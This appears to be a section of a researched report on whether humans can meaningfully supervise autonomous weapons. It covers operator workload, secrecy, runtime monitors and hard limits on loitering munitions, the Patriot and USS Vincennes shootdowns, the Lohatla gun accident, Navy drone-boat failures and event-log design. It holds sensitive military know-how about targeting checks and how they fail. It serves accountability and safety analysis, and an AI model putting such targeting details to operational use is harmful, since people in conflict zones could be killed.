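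Some field results look far more favourable. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) concludes that one person can, based on a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One person completed missions with a swarm of that size, although their estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold. Julie Adams, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that earlier, more pessimistic work had concentrated on ground robots, which face kerbs and other barriers that aircraft often avoid.

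The swarm's commander could also give one order to many robots, which greatly reduces the interaction time for each. This helps the commander send 100 drones to search a town, but not check 100 labels, because each label has its own image. Neglect time is also a poor guide here, because a munition can fly well without attention while it prepares to attack a bus. And if six munitions choose targets at the same moment, the operator has about six seconds for each, whatever the formula predicts for an average minute.

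### Secrecy

Sometimes an operator can't see how a weapon works, even if its rules are simple, because the information is kept secret. A company may treat its software as a trade secret, and a government may classify the signatures that the weapon compares with its sensor data.

Some stages are hard to show for good military reasons. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts the AI software on its drones because an enemy can copy captured hardware within weeks, and encryption makes the software much harder to reproduce. Ukrainian companies also sell guidance as separate modules for other manufacturers' drones, so the firm that builds a drone may know little about the software that steers it. An army can reduce the problem by making test results and access for its own cleared specialists a condition of purchase. The operator doesn't need the source code to see an image, a label or a sensor failure.

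Information sent to the operator may also help the enemy. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes how Russians intercepted a Ukrainian drone's video feed, which revealed how the drone's terminal guidance worked. If the munition also transmitted "rejected: no radar signal" beside each silent lorry, an enemy who read those messages would learn to switch the radars off. Transmitting can also give away the sender's position, even if the enemy can't decode the message.

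Encryption and short bursts of data reduce the risks of transmitting, and the munition can keep the detailed data behind its decisions on board. During an attack, it is worth some risk to send the picture and the sensor status, because the operator can use them to stop a mistake, but not to send a full list of the network's features, which she couldn't use.

### Can experience replace an explanation?

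Wood and Rebera argue that people can use some opaque systems responsibly, but that, other things being equal, a commander should not deploy one. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. In their view, a commander should consider an opaque system when she would otherwise run out of judgement before the critical decisions are over, and when simpler systems or other people can't relieve her. If she doesn't understand what mistakes the system might make, she should not use it. If she has a partial understanding, she should set tighter limits on where and for how long it operates.

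They argue that an operator can get to know a machine through experience, including where its abilities end. A skilled animal handler can't inspect a dog's brain, but she notices small signs of what the dog is about to do and when it is struggling. In their view, explanations can help an operator get to know the machine but can't replace experience.

The comparison is useful, but it suits some weapons better than others. Handlers see their dogs' mistakes, whereas a weapon's operator may never learn that she hit the wrong lorry. A handler also works with the same dog over time, but CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain recognition software to cope with new decoys and camouflage. Each update may change the weaknesses an operator has learned to expect. Wood and Rebera themselves observe that developers may replace a model before anyone has fully reviewed it. Operators may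 also have little time to get to know a system, since CSIS reports that training on systems with autonomous features can take as little as 30 minutes.

Testing fills part of the gap, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the network. If a weapon makes no identification errors in 300 independent trials, its makers can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1% in those conditions, because a weapon with a 1% error rate would complete 300 trials without an error only about 5% of the time. The result doesn't provide the same assurance for conditions that weren't tested, such as snow or a new decoy, or for the weapon after a software update.

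Human Rights Watch objected that operators who don't understand a system's conclusions may be unable to scrutinise them. Wood and Rebera accept much of this. In one of their examples, an opaque program flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human who reviews the video catches the mistake. If the same program controls an autonomous weapon, the error may lead straight to an attack that nobody can stop. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where experience and testing can be trusted. They are a reasonable basis for using a defensive system that faces the same few kinds of missile, one of the uses Wood and Rebera suggest, but a much weaker basis for using the munition over farmland, where there are lorries and the weather changes.

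### Designs that need less explaining

Engineers can also build a weapon so that less depends on understanding its network. One way is to add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the system while it operates and can warn the operator or block an action. The monitor only has to detect when a condition for trusting the network's label no longer holds, which it can do without explaining the label.

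Some monitors look for unfamiliar input. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) tested a network that predicts safety from camera images. The network's chance of ranking a random safe case above a random unsafe one, which would be 0.5 by guessing, dropped from 0.944 in familiar conditions to 0.676 in the dark. Separate anomaly scores distinguished familiar images from unfamiliar ones substantially better than simple alternatives did. But those scores came from another learned model, which can also fail in unexpected ways.

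A simpler monitor could require two sensors to agree. In the earlier example, the camera software mislabels about two of the 40 lorries as radars. Suppose the munition may attack only if its receiver also detects a radar signal from the same vehicle, and the receiver wrongly links a signal to one lorry in 50. If the two kinds of error are independent, the expected number of false targets per search drops from 2 to 0.04, or one in every 25 searches. However, a radar crew can then protect itself by switching the radar off. The errors also may not be independent, because a lorry parked beside a working radar could appear to be the source of its signal.

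Wood and Rebera accept that a machine can sometimes oversee another machine, since it doesn't tire or lose concentration, but they think people are better at noticing something important that nobody told them to look for. A monitor that compares radio signals will not flag a clinic beside the radar unless somebody has programmed it to check for the clinic.

Hard limits go further, because they prevent an attack whatever the network outputs. A small program outside the network could keep the warhead unarmed unless the munition was inside its permitted area. The program would need the munition's position, and jamming of satellite navigation is routine in Ukraine, but a clock is harder to jam. At 100 km/h, a munition that disarms itself after ten minutes can't strike anything more than about 17 km from its launcher, ignoring wind, even if its navigation fails completely.

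Limits on target type are harder to enforce. An instruction to attack only radars doesn't protect the television van if the network that mistook it for a radar also decides whether it meets the limit. The check has to use something the network doesn't control, such as the list of radar frequencies. Its result is easy to show. When the munition approaches the van, the screen can read "attack blocked: no radar signal", which the operator can understand without an explanation of the 0.87.

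## What went wrong in the Patriot and USS Vincennes shootdowns?

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Unlike the students in the laboratory experiments, these crews were trained and in a war zone, and people died when they accepted a wrong label. Investigators later reconstructed much of what the crews' screens had shown.

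A Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it, so under the American definition it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Vincennes relied more on people. Its computers tracked the airliner, but the crew decided what it was and the captain turned the firing key.

### The British Tornado

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. In 2003 its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

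At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry, reports that the radar tracked the aircraft as it began its descent, but the software misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria for a missile's flight profile were based on the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

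The battery also sent the aircraft an "identification friend or foe" signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. It received no reply, which the software counted as another sign of a missile. The battery's crew then saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules of engagement allowed it, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

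A missing reply was weak evidence of a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the encrypted version of this identification system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the equipment had failed on one flight in 1,000, friendly aircraft would have failed to reply on about 41 flights, more than four times the number of Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged.

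The crew lacked other evidence that could have shown the label was wrong. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. Coalition aircraft could also answer on an unencrypted mode, but the battery didn't have the codes loaded. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would have made no difference if the Tornado's equipment had lost all power.

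Time would also have helped. Had the crew waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

The Tornado's crew also couldn't tell that their identification equipment had failed. The inquiry concluded that it had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for returning with failed equipment.

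The inquiry established that the Patriot crew acted on a wrong classification with very little independent information to check it against. It listed eight contributory factors, including the Tornado's route and the instructions given to its aircrew, but did not rank them, so it doesn't establish that a better display alone would have saved the aircraft.

### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before a battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned the launchers to "ready". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes this change in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

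On 2 April the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for an attack, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

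The two mistakes involved different kinds of information. The false track was a detection error, so even a screen that displayed it faithfully would have misled the crew. The order was a mistake about the weapon's mode. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A message beside the command, such as "ready: will fire automatically", would have addressed both possibilities.

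An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it thought he had enough evidence after launch to stop the engagement. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight bias. If the board was right, the F/A-18 was shot down partly because people failed to use information they had. The public evidence is limited. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and its summary says there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

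### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Hawley traces the accidents to decisions made long before 2003. A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that the logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there in a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes were much more likely.

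He describes Patriot's software as "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. Automatic mode was also mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it gave crews guidance not to use that mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley thinks the Army became complacent after the war and relied on automatic mode without preparing people to supervise it. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers and urged caution, without success.

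Hawley's earlier warnings give him a stake in this account, but the official findings support much of it. The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, its displays and its software were a poor match for the war. These suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered the enemy missiles engaged by more than 4,000 to one.

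A low error rate could still make a large share of the alarms false, as with the lorries mislabelled as radars. There were two mistaken engagements in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,500, but Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft.

Some relevant information may have been on the Patriot crews' screens. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* recounts that Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, asked for a review in 2004 partly because he worried about crews' "lack of cognizance" of what their displays were presenting. He described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His concern suggests that the crews did not simply lack information, but it was a reason for starting a review, not a finding about what either crew had overlooked.

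### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai with about 290 people on board. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby. Its crew knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the American holiday weekend.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes between takeoff and the missile strike.

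The radar accurately detected the airliner over the runway, 47 nautical miles away. It could not measure the aircraft's size, and the ship's combat system, Aegis, was not designed to identify types of aircraft. Before anyone had examined the airliner, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", the standard label for aircraft coming from Iran under the regional command's guidance.

The next error came from a separate panel that showed aircraft identification codes. An operator saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. But the panel queried a fixed area, which the operator had to move to follow the selected aircraft. He had left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day could have carried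 its signal to the ship.

Aegis never linked that military code to the airliner. It recorded only a code in a mode that both civilian and military aircraft use. Even so, another operator added the tag "F-14" to the large screen. Only one officer challenged the label. He jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him.

Rogers told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. They agreed but told him to warn it first. They had no usable live data link, so they couldn't check the identification. The ship and others nearby radioed repeated warnings, but these didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency.

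Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away because the ship had picked up no radar emissions that would confirm it was a fighter. During about the last half-minute before he decided to fire, the officer who relayed information about aircraft reported that it was descending. It was actually climbing, as the ship's own data showed throughout. The table compares those data with what three operators later recalled.

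| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the ship's data | Altitude an operator recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Missile impact, at 8 nautical miles | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Rogers turned the key at 9:54:05 a.m. Bahrain time. The missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and struck after another 21 seconds. The crew wrongly reported that they had destroyed an F-14, and more than nine hours later a written report still incorrectly gave the aircraft's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending.

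### Why did the crew report a descent?

The correct altitude was available in the control room, but only on small readouts at individual consoles. Four large screens showed the aircraft's position, course and speed, but couldn't show its altitude in real time. Rogers normally left the readouts to operators who had more training in using them, and he was concentrating on the gunboats.

The captain of the Vincennes relied on an air-warfare adviser. A readout directly in front of the adviser would have shown that the airliner was climbing, but he repeated the operators' spoken reports without checking it. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told investigators. He knew the operators and thought them reliable. His error came from misplaced trust in colleagues rather than automation bias.

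The adviser also had to speak on a radio circuit, which reduced his ability to make his own assessment. A less experienced officer had taken over his usual post as air-warfare coordinator, and General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought this removed a check on incoming information. The data tapes show that as the ship prepared to fire, the less experienced officer's console repeatedly prompted him to select a weapon, and he pressed "engage" four times before he pressed the right button.

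The ship's radio warnings also showed that the aircraft was climbing. Between 9.49 and 9.52 they gave its altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. Anyone who had compared them would have noticed, but the crew were listening to several circuits at once while the ship turned sharply and fired its guns.

The inquiry considered several explanations for the false reports:

- A Navy psychiatrist and physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment". Once the operator was convinced that a fighter was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit.
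- He may have read out only the range, which was falling, and others may have taken it for altitude. At 12 nautical miles the airliner was at about 12,000 feet, so the two numbers were easy to confuse.
- He may have misread his own readout and swapped range and altitude.

None of these is established. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the report, wrote that it had not satisfactorily reconciled the reported descent with the data. The recollections are also imperfect evidence of what people saw before the launch. The inquiry found that one remembered altitude, 7,800 feet, matched the height of the falling wreckage 33 seconds after the missile hit the airliner.

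Another possible source of confusion was the airliner's track number, which changed early in the flight from 4474 to 4131. A British ship later used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 nautical miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that one operator remembered for the airliner, which was actually flying at about 380. The inquiry ruled out a confusion of tracks on the data link. It didn't explain the similar speeds, which may be a coincidence.

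Officials also disagreed about whether the false descent changed the outcome. Crist thought the last report of it "may have been pivotal". The chairman thought correct altitude data would probably not have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. Fogarty's team concluded that Rogers acted prudently on what he was told, but might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's information. All were American officers judging other American officers, and they did not have the airliner's flight recorder, which Iran was best placed to provide.

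The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, noted the airliner at 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat, partly because of its course and the absence of fighter radar. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a flight for pilgrims to Mecca, although the officer they said they told did not remember this. But the airliner wasn't heading for the Sides, which made a calm judgement easier. On the Vincennes, Rogers had known about the possible threat for less than four minutes.

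The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988* describes a 1992 thesis that looked beyond individual stress and used organisational factors to explain the accident. Fogarty's evidence gives this approach some support, since the adviser's extra radio duty and the change of coordinator were decisions about how to organise the crew.

### Missing evidence and unused evidence

The main difference between the accidents is where the evidence against the wrong conclusion was.

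| Aircraft | Wrong conclusion | Evidence against it | Where it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Anti-radiation missile | The wider air picture; a coming change in flight path | With other units, or not yet available |
| F/A-18 | Ballistic missile; launchers could be readied without firing | Radar interference; the batteries' automatic mode | Interference identified afterwards; mode set at the batteries |
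| Flight 655 | Descending F-14 | Rising altitude; no military code linked to the track | On the ship's own consoles |

A fuller view might have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, if they had time to use it. On the Vincennes, the equipment already showed the most important fact, that the airliner was climbing. The decision-makers needed that fact displayed where they would notice it, and someone needed to check the spoken reports against it. An arrow marked "climbing" on the large screen would have been easier to use than a changing number on a small readout, because nobody would have had to remember the previous value.

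The two sets of recommendations seem opposed because the crews made different mistakes. The Patriot crew accepted the software's interpretation of a track, and the Defense Science Board wanted operators to be more involved in the system's decisions. On the Vincennes, people were heavily involved but disregarded a measurement, and following the computer's data more closely might have prevented the attack. Operators generally have more reason to trust an altitude reading than the label "missile". But measurements can also be wrong, as the false track before the F/A-18 shootdown shows, so they too need to be checked against a second source.

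In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that automation has narrowed the operator's role in air defence. They examine these accidents alongside the shootdowns of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, and treat the challenges as inherent in how people and machines interact. Patriot fits their argument well, because its crew could formally stop an engagement, but their training and the time available left them little to do but accept the software's output.

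The Vincennes shootdown fits this explanation less well because its operators had a broad role. They chose the labels, issued the warnings and advised the captain, who made the final decision, but they had too many tasks at once. Giving the Patriot crew more to do could therefore overload them too, unless the system also reduced their other work.

### Real attacks and later changes

Automated air defence systems have also stopped real attacks. In 2003 Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was protecting. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. A crew that waited for complete certainty before every launch might have let a missile through.

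This is a strong argument for automating defence against ballistic missiles, but a weaker one for the way Patriot identified anti-radiation missiles. If Hawley's total of 11 engagements is complete, Patriot engaged the nine ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft, but no actual anti-radiation missiles. Tighter criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles could have protected the Tornado without slowing the response to ballistic missiles.

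The first change to procedures after the Tornado shootdown was to put the Patriot launchers on standby. This prevented an immediate automatic launch, but it also meant that bringing the launchers to "ready" could now let the system fire. Commanders had not made that consequence obvious to the person taking the step, and the F/A-18 was shot down ten days after the Tornado.

The British response dealt more directly with what people could see. The commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended that the cockpit display a warning for every type of identification failure, and that each aircraft complete a check with a control authority after takeoff. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations. The Defense Science Board called for changes to Patriot's software, displays and training.

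After the Vincennes accident, Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification panel follow the selected aircraft. He also suggested flying target drones on airliner routes during missile exercises, so that crews could practise telling drones from airliners. The chairman wanted further work on the displays so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest.

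Hawley later led the Army's efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant. In 2017, 14 years after the shootdowns, he wrote that the Army still did not fully understand how different Patriot's crowded airspace was from the conditions engineers had designed its automatic mode for.

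## How does poor visibility hinder finding the cause of a fault?

Fogarty's team could reconstruct the Vincennes shootdown because the ship, its crew and its data tapes survived. A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, so if it hits the wrong vehicle, investigators may have only the wreckage, the operator's memory and whatever data the munition transmitted before impact. They have to use these to work out which stage of the weapon's decision went wrong, because a fault at each stage needs a different repair.

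### One symptom, five causes

Suppose an army sends the munition from the earlier examples to attack a radar lorry, but it hits a television van. At least five faults could cause this.

| Cause | What happened | Record that would distinguish it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong set-up data | An old target list included vans with satellite dishes | The limits stored at launch, compared with the written orders | Correct the list and the loading check |
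| Deceived sensor | An enemy transmitter beside the van imitated a radar | The raw radio signal, compared with another receiver's | Better detection of false signals |
| Misidentification | The network labelled a clear image of the van "radar" | The original image, the label and the scores for other labels | Retrain the network or require a second sensor |
| Bad selection rule | The van had the right label, but the rule allowed attacks on any vehicle near a radar signal | The labels, the rule applied and the objects it rejected | Rewrite the rule |
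| Guidance shifted after lock | The munition chose a real radar, then followed the van as it drove past | The chosen object's position, and the tracking images until impact | Change the tracking software |

A record of the final action would look the same in every row. It would read "attacked object 14", followed by a time and a position. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the probability of an explanation, shows why this doesn't help:

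P(cause | record) = P(record | cause) × P(cause) / P(record)

All five causes would produce this record, so investigators who gave each cause a 20% chance before reading it should still give each a 20% chance afterwards.

The label on object 14 is much more informative. If it was "television van", the weapon identified the van correctly, and the fault is probably in the target list or the selection rule. If it was "radar", the likely causes are a false signal to the sensor, a misidentification or a shift in guidance. Investigators could check for a shift by comparing object 14's position with the point of impact, and use the original image and radio signal to distinguish between the other two causes. Causes can also combine, as when a false radio signal turns an uncertain label into a confident one. Repairing either the receiver or the network could then have saved the van.

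### The South African gun

On 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during a training exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. Crews could operate the gun manually or under computer control. *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, describes eight guns in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. The crews had set the guns to manual, which meant aiming each one and then clamping its barrel in place. The gun at the right-hand end stopped firing, technicians repaired it, and its crew resumed firing. The gun then swung all the way to the left, towards the other guns, and one barrel fired a burst.

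The gun was not choosing targets in that mode, so it was not acting as an autonomous weapon. But investigators faced a similar problem, because several faults could have turned it towards the other crews.

Even the length of the burst is uncertain. Lekota's statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second, and Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes him as saying one-eighth of a second. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reported eight shells in two seconds. The one-eighth figure implies at least 120 shots a second and Engelbrecht's implies four, so at least one is badly wrong. An early press report, Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), described hundreds of shells. A time-stamped record of each shot would have shown how many shells the gun fired and how long the burst lasted.

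Some people suspected the software. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on air defence upgrades in the 1990s, told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. He also said he had heard that Oerlikon had warned against fully automatic control of this model. Jim O'Halloran of Jane's, a defence publisher, thought a mechanical failure was more likely. He suggested in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) that a jammed shell could have set off other ammunition and sent the turret spinning.

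Semono's *Lekota* (2008) reports a third explanation. The army's board of inquiry found a broken connection between the lever that selects the hand motor and the gearbox that turns the gun sideways. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. According to Engelbrecht, the board and the police ruled out a software fault and human negligence.

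The sheared pin survived as evidence, so the board's investigators could examine it weeks later and compare it with the pins in other guns. A software fault might have left no trace once the power was off, and the defence commentator Helmoed-Römer Heitman warned at the time that if a computer error was to blame, the reason might never be found. Inquiries that depend on surviving parts are therefore more likely to find mechanical faults, even where software faults are just as common. The board may still have been right, but this bias is a reason to want records from the software as well.

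A sheared pin may not be enough by itself to cause such an accident, since the reports mention no similar accident with the other guns that had sheared pins. The broken connection was part of the mechanism for selecting hand operation, so the lever's position may not have matched what the gearbox was doing, which could have misled a crew member who looked at the lever about the gun's mode. Lekota's account mentions no warning of the fault, and the crews beside the gun had two seconds at most to notice that it was turning.

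Young still suspected negligence. He told Engelbrecht that end-stops, which physically limit how far a gun can turn, seemed not to have been in place. He and the board could both be right, since a broken pin could have started the swing and end-stops could have stopped it. Outsiders had trouble checking either claim. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, an opposition party complained that the completed report was still unpublished under Lekota's successor, although he had promised to make the results public.

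### The US Navy's drone boats

The US Navy had trouble with uncrewed boats in at least three tests in 2025. These incidents show how hard it can be to trace a bad command when several companies supply the boats and their software, though none involved a weapon fired at the wrong target.

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that ran on Anduril's Lattice software. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says more than a dozen didn't follow their instructions and automatically idled. Sailors could see the boats sitting motionless in the water, and towing them to shore took until 9 a.m. the next day. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which reproduces part of the Journal's report, says four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration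 was corrected. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military.

The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril responded to reports of its failures by writing "we do fail … a lot". It also argued, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, that such incidents are a small part of the thousands of tests it runs each year. That is a fair point about how often its products fail, but it doesn't explain why these boats rejected their inputs. A boat could idle because of a wrong configuration or because a safety check correctly rejected a bad command.

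On 23 June a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a California harbour when the uncrewed boat accelerated and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson cited a preliminary finding that the uncrewed boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributed the command to a human participant, which the Navy's statement to DefenseScoop does not do.

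In July a boat built by Saronic stalled in another test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a boat built by BlackSea hit the stalled boat and vaulted over its deck. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, cites an anonymous source with direct knowledge of the June and July incidents, who blamed them on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

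After the collision, the Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which provided autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Pentagon did not answer Jeans's questions about the pause or the cause of the accidents, so the pause is weak evidence that L3Harris's software was at fault.

Reuters obtained videos of the July collision that show one boat hitting another, but not whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, chose a bad route around it, or never received an order to stop.

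### What an event log must contain

To separate such causes, investigators need a log that covers every stage and the links between them. For the munition, it should contain at least the following:

- **Software version.** This includes the network's weights, the selection rules and the set-up data. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, lets engineers confirm later that they have exactly the same file.
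- **Sensor inputs.** The original images and radio signals matter most around each decision. A processed image may already contain the error that investigators are looking for.
- **Rejected alternatives.** Scores of 0.51 for "radar" and 0.49 for "television van" suggest a close call that a second look might have corrected. If "radar" scored 0.99, the network probably confuses the two more deeply.
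- **Mode changes.** The log needs the mode that someone ordered, the mode the munition actually entered, and what caused the change. The South African gun's lever is a reason to record the first two separately.
- **Operator commands.** Each command needs a sender, a destination and the times at which the operator sent it, the munition received it and the munition acted on it. After the June accident, such a record could have shown whether the engine command came from a person's console or from software.

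Investigators also need a copy of what was on the operator's screen. Without it, they might find an image of the television van in the munition's memory and assume the operator saw that image, when the link had sent her only the label "radar".

### Why logs fail

When the munition explodes, it may destroy its own log. The operator's console can keep her commands and everything that reached her screen, but most of the evidence about how the munition identified its target stays on board. With the figures used earlier, ten images a second for 45 minutes come to 27,000 images, or 54 gigabytes at 2 megabytes each. A small memory card could hold them, but it would have to survive the blast, and investigators would have to recover it from enemy territory.

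A radio link can carry only a small part of the log. At 200 labels a second and 100 bytes per label, the labels alone take up 54 megabytes over the whole flight. A link of 10 kilobits per second could carry about 3.4 megabytes in that time, or one-sixteenth of the labels and none of the images. The designer should give priority to mode changes, the chosen object, its closest alternatives and one small image.

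Storage becomes a problem for systems that operate for days. A boat with five cameras recording at the same rate would produce about 8.6 terabytes a day. Its designers might save space by keeping images only when the software detects something. Investigators could then examine a false label, but they would have no images of an object the software missed.

Mismatched clocks can also hide the cause of a fault. Suppose the operator's console records an abort command at 14:03:20, and the munition records passing its last abort point at 14:03:21. If the munition's clock was two seconds fast, it passed that point at 14:03:19 and the command came too late, but the records would make it look as though the munition failed to respond to a command sent in time.

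Engineers can estimate the difference by exchanging messages during the flight. The console sends a message at t₁ on its own clock, and the munition receives it at t₂ and replies at t₃ on its clock. The console receives the reply at t₄. The munition's clock is then ahead by:

offset = [(t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₄)] / 2

Suppose the console sends a message at 0 seconds and gets the reply at 2 seconds by its own clock, while the munition's clock records receiving and answering the message at 3 seconds. If messages take equally long in both directions, the munition received the message at 1 second by the console's clock, so the munition's clock is two seconds ahead. Jamming can make this estimate wrong by delaying messages more in one direction than the other, so the log should also number the messages to preserve their order.

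Sometimes the vendor controls access to the log. The file may open only in the vendor's software, and the vendor's engineers may be the only people who know what each entry means. That gives a company influence over an inquiry into its own product. With the drone boats, investigators might need records from a boat builder and a separate software supplier, each of which could gain from blaming the other. An army can reduce the problem by requiring a documented log format and keeping its own copy of the logs. It also needs to hear about faults elsewhere, as the unreported pin failure shows.

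### Why a replay may not reproduce the fault

With a complete log, engineers can feed the recorded inputs back into the software and see whether it makes the same mistake. They can then remove one input at a time, such as the radio signal, to find out which one mattered.

A learned system may behave differently in the replay if the vendor has retrained the network since the attack, or if the log contains compressed images that lack a detail present in the originals. Some systems also make random choices, which engineers can repeat only if they recorded the starting values.

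Identical software and inputs can give slightly different results on different hardware, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, starting with 10¹⁶, adding 1 and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the computer can't store the extra 1. Subtracting 10¹⁶ before adding 1 gives 1. The differences inside a network are usually tiny, but they can change the decision when a score is close to the threshold. If the munition may attack only at a score of 0.85 or higher, a change from 0.8501 to 0.8499 turns an attack into a rejection.

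A munition's flight is also hard to replay, because each label the software assigned affected where the munition flew and therefore what its camera recorded next. If the software steers slightly differently in the replay, the recorded images no longer match the munition's position. Engineers can continue in a simulator, but they have to invent the missing views, which may not contain whatever caused the original error. A replay without the fault is therefore poor evidence that the software was sound.

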